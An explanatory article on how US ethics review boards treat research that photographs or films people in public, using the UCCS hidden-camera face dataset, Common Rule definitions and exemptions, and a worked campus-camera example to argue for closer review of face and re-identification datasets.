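# Research on images of people in public: why ethics boards often exempt it, and the case for closer review

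## What does an institutional review board review, and who has to ask it?

In the United States, researchers who want to study people must usually submit their plan to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at a university, hospital or other institution that reviews research on human subjects before it starts. Research that only films or photographs people in public places often gets very little review, or none. In 2012 and 2013, for example, Terrance Boult, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), set up a camera in an office window and aimed it at a pavement some 150 metres away, where students walked to and from class. The camera took over 16,000 images of more than 1,700 people without their knowledge, AP reported. Military and intelligence agencies helped fund the work, which aimed to improve face recognition at long range. The campus board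 had classified the collection as exempt. Boult's laboratory explains in UCCS's *Addressing concerns from the non research community* that this was because the students were in a public space and the researchers did not interact with them.

The legal meaning of "exempt" is narrower than the word suggests, and it doesn't mean that the rules for research on people are irrelevant to a study.

### Why review boards exist

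American rules on research ethics grew largely out of scandals in medicine. The best known is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the course of syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors never told the men what they had, and kept withholding penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Press reports led to the end of the study, and Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act required institutions seeking federal health research money to have review boards, and it set up a commission to set out the principles those boards should apply. The commission published them in 1979 as the Belmont Report.

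UCCS's *Human Research Protection Program (HRPP) Standard Operation Procedures (SOP)* (2025) explains three principles for the campus's researchers. Respect for persons means that people should take part voluntarily and know enough to decide, which is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence requires the investigator to protect people from harm and look to their well-being, so a board weighs the likelihood and severity of harm, including social, legal and economic harm, against the expected benefit. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research, so an investigator should not pick a group simply because its members are easy to reach. Students who pass a professor's window every week are very easy to reach, though their situation differs from that of the campus's examples, welfare patients and institutionalized people.

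The principles gained legal force through the Common Rule, a regulation on human subjects research that many federal departments share. Each department publishes its own copy, and the health department's is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) contained a revised text due to take effect in January 2018, but the agencies delayed it by a year. The older version therefore still applied when the Colorado Springs camera was running.

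The review framework took shape around biomedical research and the need to tell a clinical study from ordinary treatment, as Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) point out in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. Its model case is an investigator who meets a patient and does something to them. Photographing people across a lawn with a telephoto lens fits that model badly. Specialist guidance for people who study faces and fingerprints also came late. Chapman, Hicklin and Taylor (2023) explain that they wrote *Beginners Guide to Biometric and Forensic Science Human Subjects Research Protections* because the existing advice from health agencies did not specifically address biometrics.

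A board under the Common Rule has at least five members (UCCS asks for seven). One must have mainly scientific concerns, one mainly nonscientific concerns, and one must have no other tie to the institution. The board reviews the risks to the people in the study, how the researcher selects them, and the arrangements for consent and privacy. Federal officials ask board members to leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", according to Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019). In the same article, Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who chairs a committee of IRB leaders at the health-care provider Geisinger, gave the example of building a nuclear bomb. If the work involved interviews, she said, the board would consider the risks to the people interviewed but not the later annihilation. On that reading, a board reviewing a face recognition study considers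 what could happen to the people in the pictures, but not what the finished software could do to everyone else.

### The four outcomes

A university's research office can give a project one of four answers, each requiring more of the researcher than the one before.

The lightest answer is "not human subjects research". A project gets this answer if it has no human subject or if it is not research as the regulation defines it, a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Roughly, a human subject is a living person whom the researcher deals with directly, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Without a human subject, none of the Common Rule's protections apply, so the rule requires neither consent nor board review. Some researchers can decide this themselves. At UCCS, staff whose work is clearly journalism or oral history need no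 review, and the office asks only those who are unsure to write in.

Researchers can still have other duties when a project is found not to be human subjects research. In October 2015, Charles Romine, who directed a laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, told a colleague that the agency's human subjects office had made this finding about a project to test face and tattoo recognition on data from the Michigan State Police. *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-0012* (Romine, 2015) still required the colleague to send the agency's lawyers a data transfer agreement with the police before starting.

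An exempt study does have human subjects, but it falls into one of the eight low-risk categories that the regulation now lists. Two of them matter for images. One covers the observation of public behaviour, including visual recording, and the other covers the reuse of existing information, some of it publicly available. An exempt study has to comply only with the conditions of its category and the Common Rule's section on exemptions, according to the regulatory text in Ohio University's *Exempt research*. In some cases the category's conditions include a "limited" review, in which the board checks only how the researcher will protect privacy and keep the data confidential.

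The practical effect of exemption varies by campus. Under the University of Arizona's *Exempt research* (2020), exempt studies need no renewal and the board does not review minor changes. Researchers do not have to document consent for exempt work, but CU Boulder's *Exempt Research* requires some consent process wherever researchers interact with participants. Even this stricter policy would not cover filming with a hidden camera, because it involves no interaction.

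Exempt research is still human subjects research, as Millersville University's *Levels of Human Subjects Research Review* notes. The exemption covers only the study as the researcher described it. *Investigator Responsibilities*, a page of advice from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says that anyone planning a change that might take the study out of its category should ask first. UCCS expects everyone who works on human subjects research to follow the Belmont Report, and the report's three principles still apply to exempt projects there, although no board will examine how well the researcher has followed them.

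The regulations do not specify who grants an exemption. In HHS's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, the department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) recommends that investigators not be allowed to decide alone, because they may have a conflict of interest. Kaushik and colleagues read the rule more strictly, as requiring an IRB to certify every exemption. OHRP is the better authority on its own regulation, and at least some universities work the way it describes. For example, under the University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval*, staff in the research integrity office write the exemption letters. So researchers normally may not declare their own projects exempt, but a project may be exempted without the committee ever seeing it.

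Expedited review is for studies that carry no more than minimal risk but don't fit an exempt category. Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. The chair or one or more experienced members review the application for the board. They can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. The researcher submits the whole plan, obtains informed consent unless the board waives it, and needs approval before making substantive changes. The list of procedures eligible for expedited review includes image and video recordings made for research, so a study that films people may be exempt or go through expedited review, depending on whether it meets the conditions for exemption.

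Everything else goes to the full board, which discusses the study at a meeting and votes to approve it, require changes, postpone it or reject it. The board may invite outside experts, who do not vote. If no member is a computer scientist, this may be the only way to get technical advice on a camera project. Universities also set their own rules for when a study needs full review. Millersville University sends all studies of children to the full board, while UCCS can exempt or expedite some of them. Millersville also requires full review when information could seriously harm participants if others identified them. That rule, read literally, might cover a photograph of someone walking into a clinic.

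The tracks also differ in how long they take. According to UCCS's *IRB FAQ*, the campus usually processes exempt and expedited requests within 10 business days, while full review takes 25 to 50 or more. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to design a study that fits a lighter category, even if they have no wish to avoid scrutiny.

### Who has to ask

The Common Rule covers research with human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Justice Department's copy, eCFR's *To what does this policy apply?* (2026). Kaushik and colleagues describe it slightly differently, as covering institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to comply. Under the regulation's wording, the rule applies to individual projects, so a university with both federal and private grants could choose not to apply it to its privately funded studies.

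UCCS has chosen to apply the federal requirements to all human subjects research by staff and students acting in their university roles, on campus or off, "regardless of funding source". Under this policy, a study like Boult's would go to the research office whoever paid for it.

A company that collects pictures of people at its own expense usually does not have to ask a board for review. The Food and Drug Administration, however, requires review for trials of drugs and medical devices even when the money is private, some states have their own laws requiring it, and a firm may take a federal grant or consult a board voluntarily. A business that photographs a street to train its own software will rarely be required to seek review, even though a professor taking the same pictures would have a board to ask.

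### Why the research needs pictures of strangers

The Colorado Springs camera produced an image dataset, a collection of pictures with labels that record what each one shows. Each line of its label file holds the name of a picture, a number standing for a person, and the position and size of a box around that person's face. Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017) report in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* that the team cut out more than 70,000 faces by hand and could not assign an identity to about half of them.

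Computer vision software, which extracts information from images, needs such collections because it learns from examples. A program trained on a few hundred well-lit faces will fail on a blurred one under a winter cap. One team in the 2017 challenge trained its system on about nine million face images. Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) tested newer systems on the Colorado Springs pictures in *Watchlist Challenge*. The best one correctly identified 92% of the faces it was supposed to know, at a setting that allowed an average of one false match per image. Three systems from another entrant identified between 8% and 38%, probably, the organisers thought, because their training data contained too few different people. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 130 face datasets compiled over the 43 years to 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics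 reveal fields’ ethical backslide*, they concluded that the field had largely dropped its earlier practices on consent as its demand for data grew.

Boult gave the student newspaper a reason besides size for hiding the camera. Most photographs on the web show people who posed for them, he said, and people's faces change slightly when they know someone is photographing them (Schmidt (2019), in *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready*). He argued that asking permission would have defeated the purpose. The same people also appear repeatedly on a campus. Harvey (2021), in *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, quotes the researchers' observation that a student with Monday and Wednesday classes would pass the camera almost every Monday and Wednesday.

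Those repeated appearances matter only for some kinds of software. Face detection finds the faces in a picture and draws a box around each. Face recognition matches a face to a known person. It may compare two pictures, as at an automatic passport gate, or search for one face in a gallery, and in a real street it must also reject the many passers-by who are not in the gallery. Person re-identification recognises the same individual across different cameras or at different times, often from clothing and build as well as the face, and does not need a name. Researchers can also study it with people who have consented. The re-identification dataset *CHIRLA* (2025) comes from cameras in an office at the University of Alicante in Spain, where an ethics committee supervised the work and every participant agreed to both the filming and the publication of the recordings.

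## Which rules take images of people in public out of review?

Boult's laboratory said the Colorado Springs camera study was exempt because the students were in a public space and the researchers did not interact with them. Under the Common Rule, both reasons belong to the definition of a human subject, which an office applies before it considers any exemption. On a plain reading, they imply that the students were not human subjects. UCCS nonetheless treated the study as covered by the rule and exempted it. The result for the students was much the same, since neither exempt studies nor studies without human subjects normally go before the full board.

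The revised text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), and the definitions in the Social Security Administration's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* match it. To help offices apply the rule, OHRP, the federal human research office, set out its tests as yes-or-no questions in *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts*, dated June 2020. HHS warns that the charts are generalisations and that readers should consider the full text before deciding. The order of the questions matters because a project ruled out by an early question is not tested against the later ones.

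HHS has given notice that it plans to revise the rule again because the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. Gill writes as an opponent, and the newsletter focuses on consent and undue influence and does not mention cameras.

### Who counts as a human subject

An office first asks whether the activity is research. The definition covers development, testing and evaluation, so a project that builds and benchmarks a face detector qualifies if its researchers intend the results to apply beyond their own campus. The definition excludes journalism and similar scholarship that focuses directly on the particular people it gathers information about. That exclusion would cover a newspaper photographer on the lawn at Colorado Springs, but not a computer scientist who wants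 thousands of faces and has no interest in any one of them.

The rule also excludes public health surveillance, information that criminal justice agencies collect solely for their own lawful purposes, and authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence or homeland security. The national security exclusion covers operations, so military funding doesn't bring a university study under it.

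The office then checks whether there is a living individual "about whom" the researcher obtains information. A collection of Victorian street photographs doesn't meet this condition because its subjects are dead. For recent pictures, researchers disagree over whether a picture used only to train software is information about the person in it. An office that decides it isn't can end its assessment without sending the study to review.

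If the board goes on, it can find a human subject in two ways. The first is that the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and uses it. Interaction includes communication and interpersonal contact. Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulation of people or their surroundings for research purposes. Information obtained through either doesn't have to be private or identifiable, so even people who fill in an anonymous questionnaire are human subjects.

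Filming people from a window or a roof involves neither speaking to them nor manipulating their surroundings. By contrast, the older federal *Institutional Review Board Guidebook* mentions researchers who stage emergencies or fake assaults to see how passers-by respond, which plainly manipulates their surroundings. Driving a delivery robot into a crowd to film who steps aside probably does too.

The other way is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate information that is both private and identifiable. Private information includes information about behaviour in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also includes information that someone has provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, and the regulation's example is a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the person's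 identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator", or if the information comes with the identity attached.

Because of this structure, the rule can exclude even photographs that show clear faces. Identifiability counts only for information that is already private, and a person walking along a public path can hardly expect that nobody will see them. A sharp photograph of that person, even with a name written underneath, is therefore identifiable but not *private* information. If the researcher has also had no contact with them, the person is not a human subject, and the office does not have to decide whether the face identifies anyone.

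The privacy test leaves some room for argument. The word "includes" means that the definition may cover more than the two kinds of private information it lists. The phrase "no observation or recording" could also be read to cover someone who expects to be seen but not recorded. A student expects other students to see her on the way to class, but she may reasonably not expect a telephoto lens 150 metres away to record her face. The grammar favours the usual reading, in which the test is whether she could expect that neither was happening, and she couldn't. Still, an office that treated being seen and being recorded as separate expectations would have a respectable argument, and it would reach the opposite answer.

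When an office does consider identifiability, the answer depends on who holds the data and what tools are available. A professor may recognise her own students in a picture that is anonymous to a colleague in another country. The agencies considered the effect of available tools when they revised the rule. In the Federal Register (2017), they reported about 40 comments on the definition. Roughly 13 supported keeping it, and about 10 wanted to replace it with the government's broader notion of personally identifiable information or with the standard in health privacy law. The agencies made only minor changes, partly because a new definition could impose consent requirements on work that had never needed them. They promised to re-examine the term within a year and then at least every four years, and to publish a list of techniques that generate identifiable information. They expected whole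 genome sequencing to be among the first techniques they assessed.

They also took the position that an investigator does not hold identifiable private information just because a listed technique could be applied to the data. That changes only when the investigator applies the technique. On this reasoning, a folder of unnamed faces doesn't become identifiable merely because face recognition software exists, but it would once someone ran the software and attached names.

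That position is hard to reconcile with the definition, because an identity that "may readily be ascertained" is one that nobody has looked up yet. A professional association told the agencies that these words let the standard change with technology, since what a researcher could readily find out had already changed over the previous ten years. An office could follow the association and ask how easily this researcher could identify the people in her images today, or it could follow the agencies' reasoning and ask only whether she has identified them.

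### The exemption for observing public behaviour

If an office does find human subjects, it turns to the exemptions. Category 2 covers research that only includes interactions involving educational tests, surveys, interviews or "observation of public behavior (including visual or auditory recording)". The project must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- The researcher records the information in such a way that nobody can readily work out who the subjects are, either directly or through identifiers linked to them.
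- Disclosing the subjects' responses outside the research would not reasonably expose them to criminal or civil liability, or damage their finances, employability, educational advancement or reputation.
- The researcher records the information in a form that does identify people, and a board carries out a limited review.

A study needs to meet only one of these conditions. A researcher can therefore keep recognisable faces with no board involvement, provided that disclosure would do no harm of the listed kinds. Most offices would probably think footage of people walking to class meets that condition. Its wording fits images rather badly, though, because "responses" is a word for survey answers, and someone who passes a hidden camera has not responded to anything. An office could take the word to mean whatever the camera recorded, including where the person was and with whom, which seems the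 sensible reading.

The Colorado Springs project fell under an older version of this category. The *Redline of Unofficial Final Revised Common Rule* (2017), a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, shows that a study used to be exempt if people were not identifiable or if disclosure could not harm them. These are the first two conditions in today's list, except that the revision added harm to educational advancement, which makes the second condition slightly harder to meet. The revision also added the limited-review route, so a study that identifies people and could harm them, which once needed ordinary review, can now be exempt. Studies that universities exempted before 21 January 2019 stay under the old version unless the university chooses to move them.

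Limited review covers only privacy and confidentiality, so the board doesn't have to decide whether the risks are reasonable, whether subjects are chosen fairly or whether anyone should give consent. The board can use the expedited procedure, and it doesn't have to conduct continuing review unless it decides otherwise.

Category 2 is narrower for children. A study that observes their public behaviour can be exempt under the first two conditions only if the researchers take no part in the activities they are watching, and it cannot use the limited-review route. A study using a camera beside a playground could therefore be exempt under category 2 if the footage were harmless or did not identify the children, but not if it identified them and could harm them.

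Category 2 covers "interactions involving" observation, but watching from a window involves no interaction as the rule defines it. Read strictly, the exemption would cover a researcher who chats to stallholders while filming a market, but not Boult's camera. The special provision for children suggests that the drafters meant something looser, because it refers to researchers who watch without joining in. Offices commonly apply the category to pure observation. But if they read the definition of a human subject in the usual way, such studies rarely need an exemption.

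### The exemption for reusing existing pictures

Category 4 covers secondary research, which OHRP describes as using information that someone collected for a different study or a non-research purpose. A professor who sets up her own camera to record people for her study can't use this exemption. It could cover a team that downloads holiday photographs from a sharing site or gets old footage from the campus security office.

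The category has four alternative conditions, of which two matter most for pictures. Either the identifiable private information is publicly available, or the researcher records it so that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, does not contact them and will not re-identify them. (The others cover certain uses of health information under health privacy law, and federal agencies' research on their own records.)

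Information is rarely both private and publicly available. A photograph that a tourist posts for anyone to see is probably not private information, so the people in it aren't human subjects and the research needs no exemption. But information can be both when someone breaks a confidence. For example, a patient might give a hospital a photograph on the understanding that it will stay in the file, and an employee might put it online. The patient's expectation was reasonable, so the photograph looks private under the definition, yet anyone can now find it. As the exemption is worded, research that uses the photograph could be exempt.

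The definitions do not include "publicly available", so an office has to decide whether the term covers sites that require an account or sell access. Only the condition about recording information without identities requires a promise not to re-identify people. A team that relied on public availability instead could run face recognition on downloaded portraits, attach names, and argue that it was still within the category. An office might answer that attaching a name creates new information that was never public. The text slightly favors the team but doesn't settle the matter.

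Category 2 limits research on children, but category 4 applies to it on the same terms as research on adults. Researchers who film a playground themselves therefore face special limits that would not apply if they downloaded pictures of the same playground that parents had posted publicly.

### Why one project can get either answer

An office that hears about a window camera may decide that public behaviour is not private, find no human subject and answer "not human subjects research". Or it may treat the people as subjects, perhaps because it doubts that they could expect to be recorded, and exempt the project under category 2, which mentions visual recording of public behaviour. The first answer follows the definitions more closely, but the second is more cautious because the office keeps a record of the project. OHRP notes in its charts that institutions may follow the regulatory procedures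 even when they are not required to.

Neither label requires the researcher to tell the people in the pictures anything. The label matters more for the researcher's later duties, which depend heavily on local policy. At the University of Pikeville in Kentucky, *Exempt Review Criteria* requires researchers to get approval for changes to an exempt study and to report injuries or other unexpected harms. It also does not exempt any research that involves video or audio recording of subjects, although it reprints the federal category that allows such research to be exempt. As worded, this ban may not cover still photographs. At California State University, Fresno, *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* requires researchers to enter all research, exempt or not, in the university's tracking system, and a university committee must review anything with outside funding.

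North Carolina State University asks more detailed questions. On its form, updated in May 2026 and published with its *Exemption Determination Request Instructions*, researchers who make recordings must explain who or what the recordings show, with observations of public behaviour listed as an example. They must also state where they will store identifiable files, how they will move them off the camera and when they will delete them. The university asks about "re-identifiable" as well as identifiable data, a broader term than the federal one. These questions would be useful for a face dataset, but the form is only for projects that count as regulated research with human subjects. If the office finds that a camera project has no human subjects, nobody has to answer them, and Pikeville's ban on recording would not apply either.

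The heads of federal departments make the final judgement on whether the Common Rule covers a particular activity, and that judgement must be consistent with the Belmont Report. They may also require projects the rule does not otherwise cover to comply with some or all of it. An agency that funds face datasets could therefore require review of them without a change in the regulation.

### What a board must leave out

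When a camera project does reach a board, section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulation also limits the risks the board considers. To approve a study, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same paragraph, the board should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as the effect of research on public policy, among those risks.

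A board may therefore count better face recognition as a benefit of a study, because it is part of the importance of the knowledge, but may not count the wider harm that the same improvement could do. The *Guidebook* gives two older examples of excluded harms: memory research that helps advertisers encourage harmful buying, and research linking race or gender to intelligence that influences policy. It lists these as potential risks before explaining that the regulations put them outside the board's responsibility, so the clause does not assume that such effects are harmless.

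The exclusion covers only what others do with the *knowledge* from a study. If a stalker used a published dataset to learn where a student walks on Monday mornings, the harm would come from the data, and a board should consider it. The *Guidebook* lists embarrassment, lost jobs and criminal prosecution among the social harms that can follow from invasions of privacy and breaches of confidentiality. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if a company trains a recognition system on the students' pictures and sells it to the police force in their own town. One board might see this as an application of knowledge, and another as a further use of the subjects' own faces.

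The clause also does not bind the university as a whole. After a board approves a study, university officials may still review and reject it, and the regulation does not limit the grounds they can consider. They cannot approve a study that the board has rejected.

The clause does not affect most image projects, because it applies only when a board weighs risks against benefits. Boards do not do this for exempt projects, in limited review, or for projects without human subjects.

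### A camera over a campus path, in five steps

Suppose a professor works at a university that, like UCCS, applies the Common Rule to all human subjects research, regardless of who funds it. She puts a camera in her office window, pointed at a public path. She doesn't speak to anyone or change anything about the path, and she plans to publish what she learns. Each step below builds on the one before, but she may publish at any stage.

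At step (a) her software counts the people in each frame and deletes the image. If the facilities office wanted the count to decide how wide to make the path, this would not be research. It is research because the professor wants a counting method that others can use. But she has no contact with anyone, what she records happens in public, and she keeps only a number that could hardly be information about any individual. This is therefore not human subjects research, and review offices should agree, provided that the frame contains only the path. If the frame includes a ground-floor bedroom, the people inside can reasonably expect that no one is recording them, so the images count as private even though the software deletes them almost immediately.

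At step (b) she keeps the faces, and some of the people may be her own students, whom she can name. On the usual reading this changes nothing, because the walk to class was not private and so identifiability is never considered. An office that thinks people could reasonably expect not to be recorded would decide that the project involves human subjects. It would then probably exempt the project under category 2, on the ground that a picture of someone with a backpack does them no harm.

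Where the professor films matters more than the use of a camera. If the path leads to a counselling centre or an abortion clinic, or if the professor happens to film a protest, disclosure could damage someone's reputation or worse. Because the faces are also recognisable, the office would have to use the limited-review route, or ordinary review if any of the subjects were children. Children could well appear on a campus with school visits and some 17-year-old students, and the professor can't check ages from video. An office that found no human subjects would require neither review, even for filming outside the clinic, unless it accepted that people arriving there have a different expectation of being recorded.

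At step (c) she gives each person a number and links their appearances from day to day. She still has no names, but she now has a record of when and how often person 412 passes, and with whom. A semester of such records may seem more intrusive than one photograph, but the regulation defines private behaviour by its setting and has no provision for the combined effect of many observations in public. Under the regulation's wording, the project's status is therefore the same as at step (b).

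An office that wanted to object could do so in two ways. It could argue that the study involves human subjects, because nobody expects a stranger to log their movements for months and because linking the images generates new information even if each one is harmless. Or, having found human subjects, it could look harder at category 2. A number is at least arguably an identifier linked to a person, and a weekly timetable could help someone work out who that person is. Disclosure also looks riskier, since a record of who stopped walking to class in October bears on educational advancement, which the revision added to the list of harms. An office persuaded by this would require limited review. Under the older version of category 2, a study that identified people and could damage their employability or reputation would have lost the exemption altogether, but harm to their education alone would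 not have counted.

At step (d) she matches the faces to the university's student ID photographs, and the text becomes much easier to apply. Students gave those photographs for a specific purpose and can generally expect the university not to publish them, so the photographs are private information. They also come with names, so the professor is using identifiable private information and the students are human subjects. She has also applied the identifying technique, which is the act that mattered to the agencies in 2017. The main doubt arises if the university already publishes its students' portraits in an open directory.

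The exemptions no longer fit. Category 2 covers observation, but not the use of university records. Category 4 covers secondary use, but these photographs are not publicly available, and the professor cannot promise not to re-identify anyone when the project's purpose is to put names to faces. Under OHRP's charts, a project can combine several exemptions as long as every part of it is exempt. Because one part of this project is not, the whole project goes to expedited or full review, and the professor must seek the students' consent or persuade the board to waive it.

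Under the *Guidebook*'s guidance on covert observation, the board would now ask whether the intrusion is acceptable given what people could reasonably expect in that place, whether the research question is important enough to justify it, and whether a different design could avoid it. Board approval alone wouldn't give the researchers access to the photographs. NC State, for example, requires separate permission from whoever has authority over the records, and that person cannot be on the research team.

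If she had matched the faces to public social media profiles instead, the students would have been identified just as fully, but the answer would be much less certain. The profiles may not count as private information, and if they do, category 4 covers publicly available information without requiring a promise not to re-identify anyone.

At step (e) she publishes the set. The definition of a human subject does not depend on whether the researcher shares the data, so if the pictures at step (b) or (c) were outside the rule, they remain outside it when she puts them online. If her office exempted the project because disclosure would be harmless, it ought to be confident in that judgement, since publication makes disclosure certain. If the exemption rested on limited review, she told the board how she would keep the data confidential, which she can hardly do on a public website. She also needs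 the board's approval to release the named set from step (d), and the board's remit includes the risks to the students from their own data.

Publication also affects later researchers. Someone who downloads the set has no contact with the students, and can argue that public pictures are not private information, or that category 4 exempts using them because they are publicly available. That researcher's office can decide on the basis that the files are already online, even if the professor's office thought hard about the path, the clinic and the 17-year-olds.

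## Is a dataset that shows people research about those people?

The professor who publishes her campus pictures can argue that a public path is not private. Computer scientists can also argue, more fundamentally, that their research isn't about people at all. If they are right, the people in the pictures don't meet the "about whom" part of the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, whatever the setting.

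### The case that the people are only examples

Software that detects people provides the best examples for this argument. *BiHashFormer* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to find people faster in enormous wide-angle photographs, without trying to learn who they are. People usually fill less than 15% of the frame, and the software can miss a person standing on a lawn because it gives more total weight to the grass. Part of the remedy is a component that compares small regions of the picture with three learned 32-bit codes that represent "person" in general. On PANDA, a benchmark of such photographs, the system needed 37.5% less computation in its main network than an earlier system and detected people more accurately.

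The object of study here is an algorithm, and the results are figures for speed and accuracy. The researchers could have used another crowd just as well, and they learned nothing about any individual pedestrian. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats faces similarly. It describes software that divides things into parts without any training for the task, tested on photographs of birds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The faces, like the birds, serve as objects with parts to find. Harvard's lecture-hall cameras raised a similar distinction, since their purpose was to count filled seats rather than to study students.

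These pedestrians are interchangeable examples, but so are most people who take part in research, including participants in drug trials.

### What "about whom" asks

The closest reading of the phrase comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who wrote about crowdworkers, the people researchers pay online to label data or write text. Only part of their argument applies to people in pictures.

The definition of a human subject requires that researchers obtain information about a person, but the research doesn't have to be about that person. Suppose a study asks how a treatment affects blood pressure in people with a certain disease. The researchers want to learn something about everyone with the disease, but the particular patients they measure are still human subjects. Likewise, pedestrians can be human subjects even if a team obtains information about them to learn something general about detectors.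 Without a general aim, the work wouldn't count as research.

Kaushik and colleagues also distinguish information *about* someone from information that merely comes *from* them. A worker who marks the nouns in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. Researchers often do this labelling themselves without being considered subjects of their own research, so Kaushik and colleagues class the hired worker as extra staff. If supplying information made someone a subject, every laboratory member would be one. Workers do become subjects when a team randomly assigns them different tasks to see which produces better questions, because the team is then analysing how the workers behave.

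The conclusion about hired labellers doesn't apply to passers-by. Someone walking to class isn't doing any of the team's work or deliberately supplying anything. The camera records her appearance, where she is and who she is with. If a researcher walked past in her place, the images would contain information about the researcher instead.

Their underlying question still applies here: which information do the researchers analyse to reach their general finding? A worker's payment details are about the worker, but researchers don't draw their general finding from them. For a detector, what matters is that some person occupies a certain rectangle of the picture. An office could fairly call that information about the picture, so the computer scientists' argument is reasonable on this narrow point.

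Universities disagree about how much it matters whether the information collected is about the people studied. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which advises that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not be human subjects research. Loyola University's board asks whether the researcher will publish the data, and whether the methods involve identifiable private information or "direct and/or indirect interaction", which it takes to include observation. It does not ask whom the information is about. Read literally, Loyola's wording would cover filming with a hidden camera, which the federal definition of interaction would not.

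The paper also describes a loophole. One team can pay workers to produce a dataset and release it with anonymous worker numbers, without studying the workers. A second team, which has never dealt with the workers, can then use the released files to study them. Possibly neither team needs review, although a single team doing both jobs would. This has happened in language research, where a later group trained software on released datasets to predict which worker had written a given text.

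Image datasets allow the same division of labour. One team could film a square to test tracking software, and another could use the footage to study who walks with whom. The paper's main remedy, however, would not help the people filmed. It proposes adding "releases" to the list of things a researcher might do with information gained through intervention or interaction, and nobody interacts with people filmed from a window. Its suggestion that boards consider a whole portfolio of related studies together would suit images better. But that depends on researchers foreseeing what questions they or others will use the data to answer, and in machine learning, as the paper notes, the questions often come after the collection.

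### Boxes, numbers and tracks

Raw pictures become a dataset when someone adds labels, and many labels are more clearly information about people than the pictures alone. Research on person re-identification depends on these labels. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) reports that MSMT17, the largest dataset it uses, has 126,441 boxes drawn around 4,101 people, recorded by 15 cameras at different times and in different weather. Another dataset, Market-1501, follows 1,501 people across six cameras at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The cameras stood in front of a supermarket, according to *Following the Clues* (2025).

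These datasets give each person a number, and software is scored on whether its matches between pictures agree with those numbers. The researchers are therefore analysing facts such as that the shopper at camera 2 is also the shopper at camera 5. Swapping one shopper's record for another's would spoil the test, even though the researchers could have used a different 1,501 shoppers, just as a drug trial could have used different patients. By Kaushik and colleagues' question, the information is about individuals.

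Other labels are more intimate. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, examined 125 vision datasets built from public sources, including the Illicit Drug Abuse Face Database, the IIITD Plastic Surgery Face Database, and a database of transgender people before and after transition. The makers of the last took its images from YouTube videos without explicit consent. The purpose of such a collection may be to improve an algorithm, but anyone who opens the file learns something about each person's body or history from the label.

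The revised Common Rule seems to strengthen the case for counting these people as human subjects, because it covers researchers who "generate" identifiable private information as well as those who obtain it. A team therefore doesn't fall outside the rule merely because its pictures came without names and its own software identified the people in them. But the information must also be private, and a numbered track of someone crossing a public square usually isn't. The word "generate" therefore matters most when software produces something the scene didn't already show to everyone, such as a name attached to a private photograph or an inference about someone's health.

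The labels greatly weaken the claim that the data are about nobody, but they are not enough on their own to make the people shown human subjects.

### How review offices read the point

In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, considered whether face images that a researcher scrapes from websites are "really 'about' the individuals who they depict". It observed that one could raise the same doubt about laboratory samples collected to establish the normal range for a test. It concluded that the drafters of the rule had not meant offices to ask whether identifiable information is about a person, and that asking would needlessly complicate decisions about exemption.

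An earlier version, which the committee approved in July 2022 and HHS still publishes, advised more bluntly that people whose private identifiable information goes into AI research "should be considered human subjects". The October version replaced that sentence with the discussion of aboutness, but it also favors treating these people as human subjects. The committee only advises, and according to SACHRP (2022) its documents do not represent the official views of HHS or OHRP.

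The committee's view is stronger for some data than for others. Information that identifies a person is almost certainly about someone, so a separate test of whether it is about anyone adds little. But the regulation includes the words "about whom", and they must have some effect, as the cafeteria interviews show. The committee's reason for setting them aside is also partly administrative convenience.

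SACHRP also addressed a related claim, that building or testing an algorithm is not research because it produces no generalizable knowledge. It accepted this only where the algorithm will never be used beyond the original dataset. The committee reasoned that a tool meant for new data resembles a diagnostic test and should get the same degree of oversight.

None of this would do much to protect the people in the pictures. SACHRP expected the exemption for reusing existing information to cover much AI research. Most of the rest would probably count as minimal risk and go through expedited review, and a board would very likely waive consent. The committee called much AI research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

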